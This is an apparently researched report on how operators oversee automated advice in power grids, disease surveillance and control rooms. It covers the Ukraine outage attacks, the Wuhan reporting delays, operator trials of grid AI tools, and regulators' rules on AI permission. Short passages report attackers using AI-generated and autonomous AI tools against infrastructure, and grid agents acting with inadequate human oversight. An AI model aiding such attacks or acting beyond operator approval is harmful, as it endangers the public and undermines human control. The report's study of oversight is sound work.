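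Defense Daily's *Researchers confirm cyber attacks caused Ukraine power outages* reports that the attackers denied dispatchers their view of the grid and also tried to block calls from customers reporting the outage. "They sort of blinded them in every way possible," an analyst told Insurance Journal (2016). The attackers evidently thought the calls were worth blocking, although FirstEnergy's operators had discounted such calls in 2003.

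The Ukrainian operators recovered quickly by disconnecting infected computers and switching to manual operation, with staff working at the substations. They could do this because the equipment still worked by hand and people knew how to use it. As Bainbridge warned, staff who have only supervised automation for years may have lost those skills.

Operators can prepare for such attacks by deciding in advance which independent reading to check, and when. Distrusting every normal screen is impractical because nearly all of them are accurate. It also helps if the people who can provide the independent reading, such as substation crews, can contact the control room without relying on the same network.

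### Official warnings in 2026

In August 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and other US agencies warned of a campaign against Siemens controllers, small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers were using AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. A tool that seems only to read a plant's data could therefore be used to prepare an attack on the plant.

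On 5 November, five agencies issued a fact sheet about attacks on industrial refrigeration controllers. IntelFusions' *US agencies warn hackers target refrigeration controllers* (2026) reports that attackers could force units to keep heating and defrosting, or prevent operators from seeing current temperatures. Coker's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026) reports that the warning followed a series of attacks on supermarket refrigeration. Days later, the FBI warned companies of a growing threat to operational systems in general, according to KIRO 7's *FBI warns of increased ‘operational technology’ hacking threat* (2026).

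In early December, the FBI warned that attackers had used autonomous AI tools against governments and critical infrastructure since at least October. According to Monitum OT's *FBI warns attackers use autonomous AI against infrastructure and government* (2026), people direct the tools, which automate the steps from reconnaissance to data theft. Stolen details of a control system could help someone attack it later, which is the main argument for keeping such details secret.

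### Secrecy rules for US grid data

In October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, FERC removed detailed documents about energy facilities from public access. In 2003 it created a category called critical energy infrastructure information. Congress gave the category a firmer legal basis in 2015 and extended it to electric infrastructure in general, and it is now called critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII).

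Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII) is specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information about existing or planned infrastructure that could help someone plan an attack. It includes the detailed network models that utilities file each year with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), but not the general location of a power line. CEII is exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. Outsiders can ask FERC for it, but they must explain why they need it and usually sign a non-disclosure agreement. A designation lasts up to five years, and FERC can renew it.

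Separate rules in NERC's mandatory standards cover information that someone could use to gain unauthorised access to the computers that run the grid or otherwise threaten their security, such as network diagrams or collections of network addresses. NERC calls this BES Cyber System Information (BES stands for bulk electric system). Utilities must identify and protect it, authorise each person who has access, and withdraw that access promptly when the person leaves.

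Neither set of rules prevents neighbouring utilities from exchanging the readings they need to run the grid, and other NERC standards require them to. The CEII rules mainly restrict what federal agencies disclose, so they are little excuse for a gap like the one in Entergy's model of its neighbours in 2025.

Developers and researchers bear more of the burden of secrecy rules. A team that wants to train a tool on several utilities' networks may have to negotiate an agreement with each of them. It cannot then publish the models, so others cannot easily check its results. Researchers often use synthetic grids instead. A group at Texas A&M University built one with 2,000 nodes across the area of Texas without using confidential network data. Synthetic grids are useful for comparing methods, but a tool that works on one may fail on a real grid with outdated equipment records and unusual connections.

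NERC's older standards controlled access to the places where utilities stored protected information. This suited a locked room or a company server better than a cloud service, where a utility may not know which machine holds a file or which of the provider's staff could reach it. Under revised standards that took effect in January 2024, a person has access only if they can both obtain the information and use it. A cloud provider's staff therefore do not have access to an encrypted file if the provider has no key.

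However, encryption helps less when a tool has to process the data, because in most designs the software must decrypt it first. If the provider's staff can then read the data, the utility has to authorise and track them too. The revision dealt only with information, and did not settle how a utility could run its control systems in a cloud.

The rules seem reasonable for network diagrams and passwords, which few people need and could do serious harm. They are harder to justify for old network models and records of past flows, since developers need a lot of this data and it probably becomes less useful to attackers as the grid changes. Secrecy also cannot stop intruders who break into a utility's own computers, as they did in Ukraine.

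### China's automated outbreak alerts

In disease surveillance, as in grid monitoring, central staff learn of problems only through reports from thousands of places, and software searches those reports for unusual patterns. After the SARS epidemic of 2002–2003, which local officials had been slow to report, China built a system intended to let reports bypass them.

Since 2004, hospitals and clinics have entered cases of notifiable diseases directly into a national database at the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) in Beijing. Clinicians diagnose each case using uniform definitions and fill in a standard form. By 2008, about 67,000 institutions were reporting around 5 million cases a year, according to *A nationwide web-based automated system for early outbreak detection and rapid response* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2011).

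The alert software began running nationwide in 2008. A single case of a rare and dangerous disease is enough to trigger an alert. *China Infectious Diseases Automated-Alert and Response System (CIDARS)* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2017) lists plague, SARS and unexplained pneumonia among these diseases. As soon as a hospital enters a case, the software sends text messages to disease control staff at county, city, provincial and national level.

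For most common diseases, the software compares the last seven days with 15 seven-day periods from the previous three years: the same week of each year and the two weeks on either side. It sends an alert if:

cases in the last 7 days ≥ chosen percentile of the 15 earlier counts

There must also be more than two or three cases, depending on the disease, and the figures must be rising. Local staff first check an alert against other data or by phone, then investigate on site if they suspect an outbreak.

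The choice of percentile matters a great deal. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *How to select a proper early warning threshold*, tested different values on chickenpox in one district of Shanghai, using five years of earlier data. In one week of 2014 the district had 26 cases. This was above the 40th percentile (22 cases) but below the 90th (34), so only the lower threshold would have triggered an alert. They then compared a year of alerts with a statistical benchmark, which identified only one week as a possible outbreak:

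| Threshold | Alert in the benchmark week? | Alerts in the other 51 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 40th percentile | Yes | 22 |
| 75th percentile | Yes | 5 |
| 80th percentile (national recommendation) | No | 4 |
| 95th percentile | No | 2 |

Raising the threshold from the 75th to the 80th percentile would have avoided one false alert but missed the only week that exceeded the benchmark. The comparison illustrates how a small change made to reduce false alarms can also remove an important alert. However, a single week is not enough to set national policy, and exceeding a statistical benchmark does not prove there was an outbreak.

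Across all the common diseases, very few alerts led to a confirmed outbreak:

| Area and period | Alerts | Suspected after first check | Confirmed outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 221 counties, 2008–2010 | 100,629 | 1,371 | 167 |
| Nationwide, 2011–2013 | 718,476 | 8,155 | 2,490 |

There was one confirmed outbreak for every 603 alerts in the trial and one for every 289 in the later period. China CDC raised the thresholds for most of these diseases in December 2010, which may explain part of the improvement. One outbreak can trigger several alerts, so the ratios make the system look somewhat worse than it is.

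The 2011 paper estimates that dismissing a false alert takes only about ten minutes. At that rate, dismissing them took each county in the trial about 37 hours a year. Staff kept responding to alerts, unlike many of the operators in earlier examples. They answered 98.9 per cent of all alerts in 2011–2013 and completed half of their first checks within an hour.

In a pilot covering 16 diseases, software that also looked for geographical clusters reduced the number of alerts further, from 57,662 to 24,007. It detected 144 of 159 reported outbreaks, compared with 153 for the standard method.

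Other evaluations were favourable. *Hand, foot and mouth disease in China* found that the system detected 92.7 per cent of outbreaks of that disease, on average 2.1 days after the first case was reported. *Evaluation of the Performance of a Dengue Outbreak Detection Tool for China* found that it caught every reported dengue outbreak. However, such evaluations compare alerts with outbreaks that officials reported, so they cannot count unreported ones. According to the dengue study, the system would miss an outbreak if no cases entered the database.

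### The missing entries from Wuhan

In late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan began to see clusters of patients with an unexplained pneumonia. The reporting system could pick up such cases, as it had sent 760 alerts for unexplained pneumonia between 2011 and 2013, but the hospitals did not enter the new cases.

A New York Times investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald in 2020, found that hospitals in Wuhan deferred to local health officials, who withheld Covid-19 cases from the national reporting system. According to a leaked internal report, disease control offices in the city had counted 25 cases by 30 December 2019. Officials in Beijing learned of the outbreak that day because two urgent notices from the city's health commission leaked online. Some of the first cases were entered in the system only on 3 January 2020.

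The restrictions then became more formal. On 3 January, according to a leaked hospital report, a district official told a doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital that "we should report only after superiors had notified us". Between 4 and 10 January, the procedure changed so that a hospital could enter a case only after district, city and provincial expert consultations and approval by the provincial health commission. China confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and closed off Wuhan three days later.

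Officials also narrowed the definition of a case. From 3 January, patients counted only if they had been to the Huanan seafood market or had close contact with someone who had. Suppose doctors had 40 patients with the disease, of whom 24 had such a link. The official count would be 24, all linked to the market. To anyone who saw only those figures, the outbreak could appear confined to the market and its contacts. As with the four false meter readings, checking the figures against each other would not reveal the error, although each of the 24 cases was real.

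News got out by other routes. Doctors warned colleagues in private online groups, and police reprimanded one of them, Li Wenliang, for spreading false statements. ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019), a post on a US-based disease-alert service, passed on Chinese press reports about the notices. The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the outbreak from ProMED and asked China to verify it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology for the US Congress.

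The leaked information was partly wrong. Li and others had shared a laboratory report that was positive for SARS, but the virus was a new relative of SARS. Hospital sources quoted in the ProMED post cautioned that nobody could yet conclude it was SARS. An official who wanted to prevent false rumours therefore had some justification, but the warning was correct on the most important point, that patients had a dangerous SARS-like infection.

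### The official account and disputed points

According to China's official timeline, the government began regularly informing WHO on 3 January 2020. National health officials have also said they ordered Wuhan to make its first public announcement, on 31 December 2019. The central leadership blamed local officials and dismissed several of them. China revised its infectious disease law in 2025. Xinhua's *China revises law to strengthen infectious disease prevention, control* (2025) reports the official explanation that the revision addressed weaknesses exposed during the response to COVID-19.

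Whether China notified WHO on its own initiative is disputed. WHO first stated that its China office "was informed" of the cases on 31 December, without explaining by whom. The official timelines date China CDC's sequencing of the virus to 7 January, while an article by China CDC experts and others gives 3 January. China shared the sequence with WHO on 11 January.

National officials seem to share the blame with local ones. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised by the Genetic Literacy Project, found that Wuhan's authorities hid bad news and that national officials barred researchers from publishing on the virus without approval. The China specialist Michael Swaine argues that central authorities generally followed established procedures, but he faults both levels of government for the initial reporting.

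Laboratory checks could be a more innocent explanation for some of the delay in announcing confirmed cases in January. In the South China Morning Post's *China’s post-Sars reporting system may explain long delays in announcing new cases*, the infectious disease specialist David Hui said that confirming a case often took longer because it required tests in a separate laboratory to avoid errors, though he added that he was not familiar with the mainland's reporting mechanism. Such checks explain the missing entries in December less well, because the "unexplained pneumonia" category was for illnesses nobody had yet identified.

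Some doctors said they did not know how to report the early cases. To meet the criteria for unexplained pneumonia, a patient also had to show no improvement after three to five days of antibiotics, so some delay was legitimate. One patient with a persistent fever arrived at Wuhan Central Hospital on 16 December. If that patient met the other criteria, the hospital could have entered the case by about 21 December, nearly two weeks before the first entries.

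Earlier entries might have helped, but it is uncertain by how much. One study estimated that acting three weeks sooner might have prevented 95 per cent of China's cases at the time, but an earlier alert would not have guaranteed earlier action. The political scientist Dali Yang (2026), in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, points out that officials already had substantial clinical and genetic evidence by the turn of the year. In his view, they and their experts gave too much weight to the market and too little to the possibility that the virus was spreading between people. More reports, especially of patients with no link to the market, might have challenged their focus on it.

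### Central control and independent reports

Central control has advantages. Secrecy can keep useful information from attackers. Uniform definitions make reports from different places comparable, and experts who check a report before publication can prevent panic over a laboratory error. Checking also saves work, since only two of the 760 unexplained pneumonia alerts in 2011–2013 led to a confirmed case.

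But these advantages do not require anyone to hold a report back. If a case goes to local and national staff at the same time, marked as unconfirmed, experts can still check it before the public sees it. The 760 alerts came to about five a week nationwide, which China's disease control staff could evidently handle. Approval before entry avoids some of this work, but it lets one office stop a warning that everyone else needs.

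China's recent laws move towards immediate reporting. Institutions must now report emerging diseases and sudden outbreaks of unknown origin within two hours, and the law protects some reporters from liability, according to NPC Observer's *COVID-19 and China’s Newly Revised Infectious Diseases Law* (2025). A second law, on public health emergencies, requires medical staff to report through the direct reporting system within two hours and asks individuals to report too, according to Xinhua's *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (2025).

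An independent reporting route is still useful if the official one fails. In *Drawing on the Development Experiences of Infectious Disease Surveillance Systems*, Sun, Hu and colleagues distinguish systems that collect diagnosed cases from those that search news and other informal sources. The latter are faster but less reliable, and can waste investigators' time. Under international health rules, WHO may ask the country concerned to verify an informal report, and the country must respond within 24 hours. This is a sensible way to combine the two, because an unreliable source can trigger a check without anyone having to accept its claims.

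A grid could use a similar arrangement. Utilities could give their coordinator full network models in confidence, and the coordinator could test one utility's plan on the combined model and tell that utility only whether it would work. Operators would still need their own meters and a phone line to people on site, in case the coordinator's data were wrong. Their screens should clearly mark withheld or missing readings so that nobody mistakes them for normal ones.

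It also matters who runs the independent route. China has told provincial disease control authorities to set up or improve hotlines, websites and messaging accounts for the public to report signs of an outbreak, and in February 2026 it announced rewards for the first people to report a major one. China CDC coordinates these reports nationally. But Yang told the New York Times in 2020 that officials had been trying to resolve the Wuhan outbreak within the province, so a hotline run by provincial authorities might not have got the news to Beijing any sooner.

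## 2019 to 2026: machine-learning advice tested with operators

In Wuhan, the alert software could not detect cases that nobody had entered. The control engineers who balance Britain's electricity supply have had a milder version of this problem, because they had limited information on how much energy was left in the available batteries. This may partly explain why they often choose more expensive plants over cheap batteries. The published figures on these choices are useful because they come from daily work.

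Tests of machine-learning advisers have been much smaller. The grid tests described here involved one engineer and eight operators, but these people knew the work, unlike the students in many earlier experiments.

### How a grid adviser finds its options

TenneT, which manages the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany, runs GridOptions in its control room. The tool gives operators evidence for and against a range of options. It checks for overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead and proposes ways to relieve them by changing how substations connect them. This reroutes power without TenneT having to pay anyone to generate more or less.

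The software takes a forecast of the grid's state in each hour, calculates the flows and runs a contingency analysis. Then it searches for substation layouts that would reduce the worst loadings. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis written at TenneT, lists other goals for the search, including switching at few times of day and keeping the changes between layouts small. These goals can conflict, since the layout that relieves the most congestion may also need the most switching.

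In an invented case, the search might produce these results:

| Strategy | Worst loading after one failure | Substations to switch |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 118% | 0 |
| A | 106% | 1 |
| B | 97% | 2 |
| C | 99% | 4 |

Strategy C is worse than B on both loading and switching, so the software can drop it. Ranking the rest by loading would give the opposite order to ranking them by switching. Someone would have to decide how much extra switching to accept for a lower loading before naming a single best strategy. GridOptions shows the operator a table of strategies and leaves that decision to them.

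An operator may sensibly choose none of the recommendations, so counting the unused ones would overstate how much operators distrust the advice. Koster reports that TenneT's operators sometimes temporarily accept a post-failure loading of 100 to 120 per cent, knowing that an overload could follow if the wrong component failed. At other times they expect the weather or the market to solve the problem.

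Permission also depends on the type of remedy. Operators can decide to switch a substation, although they must coordinate with staff on site for safety. If they want a power station to reduce its output, they normally have to ask and pay the owner. They can order the reduction only in an emergency or a blackout.

*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that the tool so far covers only eight substations and is too slow for anything but planning the next day. The paper also reports that even simple strategies could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20 per cent.

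### Eight senior operators try GridOptions

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. Two of the five authors worked for TenneT. Each operator did 11 small tasks in the control room. Four needed no help, two had a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two asked for help more often, but nobody failed a task.

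The researchers then recorded three of the eight doing freer exercises. They had chosen two of the three for doing especially well in the first round.

| Measure | Operators | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 8 | 90 |
| Trust and acceptance | 8 | 69 |
| Usability | 3 | 92 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0 |

The operators had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but they thought AI could help with their work. The workload score of zero suggests that the exercises were too easy to show how the tool would perform on a busy shift. Viebahn and colleagues also point out that the tool never gave poorer advice during the test. The test therefore cannot show whether the operators would have noticed bad advice.

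Operators sometimes skipped the last step, a drawing of the exact switching actions, because they already knew the actions. Skipping it saves time but could let an unusual action go unnoticed.

Of the positive statements about usability, only "well integrated" was not rated highly. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) looked further into what should change, using two sessions in which senior and regional operators thought aloud as they worked. The main criticism is that information flows only from the tool to the operator. An operator can choose the data and the view, but cannot tell the tool to leave a certain substation alone and search again.

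Their proposed design would allow this, with different uses at different times:

- The day before, an operator could test a plan made for one weather forecast against another.
- Some hours ahead, the operator could fix the layout of one or two substations, rerun the search, and ask for an alert if new forecasts made the plan less effective.
- During an outage, the operator could limit the search to one region and to less than five minutes, and get a single plan.

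These are conclusions the designers drew from watching operators, not requests from the operators. They seem to fit the work. Operators often have information that the software lacks, such as which crew is busy, and an operator who can enter it has less reason to discard the whole recommendation.

### One engineer and a contingency adviser

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tested a less mature tool that its researchers had described by 2019. The AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT) displays a sequence of actions to prevent an overload or voltage problem that the next failure would cause. Its developers trained a neural network on many simulated states of one grid and the problems that failures would cause in each. For a new problem, an algorithm compares the grid's state with known stable states and works out steps towards one of them. The network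 then checks whether those steps would cause further overloads or voltage problems.

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of ACAT with one participant in a replica control room. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a shorter report on the same test, describes him as a research engineer with a doctorate who had worked for several utilities and knew real-time control room operation. After training, he solved seven problems on a standard test grid, each with and without ACAT, on different days. He wore a heart monitor and rated his trust after each trial.

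In five of the seven problems, he rated ACAT between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5 on average, about a point below the written procedures. He took longer with ACAT in four problems, took less time in two, and solved the seventh from memory. The time differences were not statistically significant.

The operator had good reasons to ignore much of the advice. ACAT identified places on the grid by number, but operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation. It often proposed cutting load, which operators treat as a last resort, and it never proposed switching lines or starting idle power stations. He solved all seven problems without cutting load. He said interpreting ACAT's advice took longer than carrying out a solution without it.

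Wenskovitch and colleagues call this disuse. The term fits only where the advice would have helped, and the evidence for that is mixed. On one problem of medium difficulty, he changed the grid about half as much with ACAT available as on his first attempt without it (a score of 182 instead of 369). The researchers take this as a sign that ACAT helped. However, he also scored lower, at 285, when he repeated the problem without ACAT, so practice probably explains part of the improvement. He took 918 seconds with ACAT and 468 on the first attempt without it, partly because he checked the recommendation more.

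In the hardest problem, the simulator could not solve the contingency analysis, the same kind of failure that Entergy reported in MISO's study before the New Orleans load cuts. The participant had to rely on the manual and, in one of the two trials, on ACAT. He removed all violations with ACAT and nearly all without it, but still trusted the manual far more than ACAT.

In one trial with ACAT, the operator found a complete solution in the simulator, then left out a step on the simulated live grid because he was confident that fewer actions would be enough. Some violations remained. Such software could also check the operator's final plan before execution, which might have caught this mistake without requiring him to accept anyone else's plan.

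### Faster responses, weaker awareness

Automated advice can also help operators respond while weakening their understanding of the plant. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, found signs of this in a simulated chemical plant. Their 48 volunteers were mostly students, many taking a master's in chemical engineering. Twenty-three worked with ordinary procedures, and the other 25 had decision support as well.

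The software used a probabilistic model of the plant to detect faults, predict the next ten minutes and choose the action with the best expected outcome. The model could recommend only a range for a setting, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), then suggested an exact value, such as 5.6. The system ignored any value outside the model's range. This check limits the harm the less transparent second program can do, provided the model's range is right.

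Volunteers with the software responded faster than those without it in two of three fault scenarios. In the third and most complex, the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that the software reduced workload, but the evidence is limited. The group with the software reported less frustration and had a somewhat lower heart rate, but overall workload scores did not differ significantly.

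The researchers measured situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, by questioning volunteers during the scenarios. The group with the software scored lower, but both groups rated their own awareness about equally, so those with the software may not have noticed that they understood less. Operators with this problem could do well for months and then struggle when the advice was wrong or unavailable, as Bainbridge had warned.

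Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest using such support mainly when time is short and encouraging operators to follow ordinary procedures otherwise, which would help preserve their skills. But operators would then depend on the software when they had the least time to check it, so they would also need to practise emergencies in which it fails.

### What operators already know about their tools

Previous tools also affect how operators see new ones. *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators. The operators said that a more volatile grid requires more active balancing, and they saw automation as essential, but they worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Some of their hesitation came from outdated systems and from having had too many tools. Operators may therefore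 resist another tool even if the new software is good.

Air traffic controllers show how people can work safely with a tool they only partly trust. For *Trustworthy AI* (2025), Procter and Rouncefield observed work in two British operations rooms, watched trainees in simulators, and held discussions with 12 controllers and with instructors. The research is part of a project to develop AI agents for air traffic control, but it examined the tools controllers already use, some of which predict conflicts between aircraft.

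One controller said that at least half of the conflicts a tool flagged were never real. Controllers had to learn to tell the false warnings from the real ones. Another thought a tool was right 90 per cent of the time and had learned where to be careful. These are impressions, and the two may have been describing different tools. But as in the earlier example of rare faults, a tool can be right in most cases even when most of its alerts are false.

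Procter and Rouncefield use the term "trust contours" for controllers' knowledge of when a tool is reliable and when it is not. Controllers learn this from experience and from colleagues, by exchanging tips and watching each other work. This detailed form of calibrated trust takes time to build, and a software update that changes when the tool is reliable could suddenly make some of it obsolete.

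The study did not measure how often controllers dismissed a real conflict. Shared experience can also spread a false explanation. At Marshall, pipeline staff were so used to column separation that they mistook a burst pipe for it.

### What one, eight or fifteen people can show

Testing with one participant can reveal some faults. ACAT's location numbers, for example, would slow down almost any operator, and the developers could fix them without a larger study. But a larger study would be needed to show how often operators in general would reject the advice, or whether ACAT makes them faster.

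TenneT tested every senior operator who used GridOptions, so for that group there is no sampling error. The uncertainty concerns future users. If each new user had the same chance *p* of failing the tasks, the chance that eight in a row would all succeed is:

(1 − *p*)⁸

If 31 per cent of users would fail, the chance that all eight users in a test succeed is still about 5 per cent. Eight successes therefore do not rule out a failure rate of nearly a third among future users. A questionnaire of 15 people is similarly imprecise. If nine of the 15 agreed with a statement, the true share among all such operators could plausibly be from about a third to more than four fifths.

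Bad advice is harder to study because a good tool seldom gives it. If 2 per cent of recommendations are bad, an operator who sees ten in a session will most likely see no bad ones. Researchers could insert bad recommendations on purpose, as some earlier experiments did, but they would have to do so rarely, or operators would become more suspicious than they are at work.

### Warning operators when confidence is low

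If operators cannot check everything, an assistant could show them when checking matters most. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists explicit reports of uncertainty among ways to make AI agents more transparent. It also mentions status indicators that separate normal from degraded or unsafe behaviour.

The case for such warnings fits an earlier account of how operators think. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes a design by researchers at RTE, the French transmission utility. The researchers write that people act on quick intuition in familiar situations and reason slowly only when something seems unusual. Experts can become overconfident and miss the unusual detail. The researchers compare current machine learning to quick intuition and fear that persuasive recommendations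 could erode operators' expertise. A low-confidence warning would prompt the operator to switch to slow reasoning.

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are bad. It marks 100 as uncertain, and these include 40 of the bad ones:

| | Recommendations | Bad | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked uncertain | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Not marked | 900 | 10 | 1.1% |

An operator who checks only the marked recommendations can catch 80 per cent of the bad ones with a tenth of the work. The ten bad recommendations left unmarked become more dangerous, because the lack of a mark gives the operator a reason not to check them. If the assistant marked 600 recommendations, operators would probably start to ignore the marks, as they ignore alarms that are often false.

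The warning also has to be based on something that tracks errors. Software can report high confidence in a wrong answer, for instance when a faulty meter feeds it a plausible value. Some warning signs do not depend on the software's confidence estimate. ACAT's developers trained it on a grid with a fixed layout, so a comparison with the current grid could warn the operator whenever maintenance had changed the layout. Al-Refai and colleagues similarly stress detecting when a system is operating outside the conditions it was designed for, and then switching to a safe mode. The operator tests described above did not measure whether such warnings improve decisions.

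### Why British engineers pass over cheaper batteries

The National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances Britain's grid. Owners of power stations and batteries quote prices for raising or lowering their output at short notice, and NESO's control engineers choose among these quotes. NESO's *Skip rates* defines a skip as an instruction issued at a higher price than an available alternative. One common version of the skip rate divides the skipped energy by all the energy NESO instructs to balance supply and demand. If engineers instruct 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) and cheaper units could have provided 32 of them, the rate is 32 per cent.

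A skip means that a cheaper unit went unused, possibly for a good reason. It does not show that an engineer rejected a recommendation. NESO leaves out units that could not respond in time or would have made an overloaded part of the network worse. But it assesses each five-minute period separately, so saving a battery for later can count as a skip even if it lowers the cost over the whole day. In congested areas, the cheapest choice at one moment can also increase the total bill, because engineers may pay a battery not to export and its operator may then try to sell the same energy again in the next period.

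Engineers in a hurry also had reason to choose one large power station over many small batteries, because sending one instruction is quicker than sending many. Energy-Storage.news' *UK: High BM skip rate for BESS bemoaned as H1 revenues crash* reports that a trade body put the skip rate for large batteries at 80 per cent between November 2022 and May 2023, and blamed outdated computers and manual work. This figure is not comparable with NESO's later ones, which use a different method.

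In December 2023 NESO's predecessor introduced the Open Balancing Platform, software that can send hundreds of instructions with one command. Energy-Storage.news' *Great Britain's battery fleet dispatching 47% more energy* reports that batteries delivered 47 per cent more energy after a later relaunch of this bulk function. Before the relaunch, larger batteries were used more relative to their size. Afterwards size made no difference, and price mattered more. This suggests that the effort of dispatching small batteries had discouraged engineers from using them, regardless of what they thought of batteries. Bulk dispatch also changes what human approval means, because an engineer who sends hundreds of instructions at once can hardly have checked each one.

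Missing data on stored energy is another obstacle. Suppose an engineer needs 50 megawatts for an hour. A 50-megawatt battery offers it at £90 per MWh and a gas plant at £110. If the battery holds only 20 MWh, it will run out after 24 minutes. An engineer who cannot see how much energy the battery holds may choose the gas plant to be safe, and will sometimes skip a full battery.

A change to the grid rules, known as GC0166, requires owners of batteries and similar plants to tell NESO how much energy they can deliver or absorb. The regulator approved it in October 2025, and owners had until 5 November 2026 to comply. NESO expects the data to help engineers schedule batteries better. In NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document*, however, it said that it did not yet fully understand how much the skip rate would change. The published figures mostly predate the deadline:

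| Units | Earlier skip rate | Later skip rate |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 43% (January 2025) | 32% (December 2025) |
| Batteries | 47% (January 2025) | 42% (December 2025) |
| Batteries | 49% (first half of 2025) | 38% (first half of 2026) |
| Pumped storage | 59% (first half of 2025) | 49% (first half of 2026) |

The figures for all types come from *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* by Dyke, who directs system operations at NESO. The half-year averages come from ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026). Dyke had set a target of 30 per cent for all types in the first half of 2026 in a letter to the industry, *Skip Rate Reduction Target* (2026), and skip rates for batteries were still well above that.

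NESO made several changes at about the same time, so nobody can credit the fall in the skip rate to the new platform alone. It trained engineers to avoid skips and assigned an engineer to battery dispatch around the clock. It also gave the control room a tool that tracks skips in close to real time and shows which units engineers should instruct next. Engineers use this decision support daily, and a log of when they followed or overruled it would be far more informative than the skip rate, because it could separate suggestions they rejected from those nobody had time to read.

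Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) disputes that skip rates are improving. Batteries offered NESO more than twice as much energy in the summer of 2026 as a year earlier, but NESO took almost the same amount as before. Most of that summer fell after the half-year whose figures favour NESO. The two accounts also use different measures. If batteries offer 200 MWh instead of 100 and NESO takes 40 each time, the share it accepts falls from 40 to 20 per cent, but the skip rate rises only if the unused offers were cheaper than what NESO bought instead. Both accounts could therefore be right, but battery owners have reason to doubt that better software alone has solved the problem.

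NESO puts the cost of skips at £2.9 million a month, a modest sum for a national grid. This excludes actions taken to manage network limits. A change in who chooses the units may matter more. According to Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026*, NESO planned that, from April 2026, engineers would set the limits for a congested area and an optimiser would decide which units to use within them. Engineers would then make fewer individual choices, so a falling skip rate would be weaker evidence of whether they trusted the software.

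### Language-model assistants for the grid

Language models could make it easier to ask such tools questions, but the published grid examples are mostly prototypes. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* presents two from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory. One, eGridGPT, combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the real grid. Operators could ask it questions in ordinary language. Its intended uses include automating outage studies, at 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes, and interpreting 1,000 alarms an hour.

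The other prototype interprets alarms. In Kroposki's example, many substations have stopped sending measurements, some lines are overloaded and the frequency is falling. The assistant offers to restart the data link, rerun the flow calculation and adjust generation, each with a yes-or-no question. It then warns of a possible energy emergency and displays the relevant procedure.

The design sensibly has the language model use simulation tools instead of calculating power flows itself. But if measurements are missing, the simulation may start from the wrong state, and the operator needs to know this before answering the other questions. A yes-or-no prompt also encourages operators to approve faster than a table of options like the one in GridOptions. Kroposki's presentation describes what the prototypes should do but gives no results from tests with operators. Kroposki also notes that security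 rules keep such tools off cloud services, so the laboratory wants a model that can run on a utility's own computers or even a laptop.

Unlike assistants, agents can plan a series of steps, use other software and act on the results. Al-Refai and colleagues reviewed proposed and implemented agents in power systems and three other fields. They found that researchers often validate agents on benchmarks that do not match operational requirements, and that human oversight is inadequate. An early mistake can carry over into later steps, and some actions on a grid cannot be undone. An operator who approves only the last step may not see that the agent misread a breaker's status at the start.

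A product launch does not show whether operators rely on the product. Atomic Canyon's assistant for US nuclear plants has been on the market since August 2026, but staff can use such a product to search documents without consulting it about a live reactor. Evidence of control-room use would need to include which operators had the tool on shift, what it could recommend, and what they did when it was wrong.

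## 2024 to 2026: what regulators and utilities permit AI to do

In September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered its utilities to list the AI tools they use and what they use them for. Such lists would supply part of the missing evidence about control rooms. Other authorities have mostly started with advice or law on what AI should be allowed to do. They broadly accept that AI can inform and recommend, and most want a person to approve any important action. That principle is hard to apply to an event like the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, when the final collapse took 27 seconds, leaving little time for a person to approve anything.

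### NERC and the final input

In November 2024 NERC, which writes the North American grid standards, published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. It states that the operator should have the final input. This allows the first two grades of permission, inform and recommend, and excludes software that acts alone. But a white paper is not a standard, so a utility could ignore it without breaking any rule.

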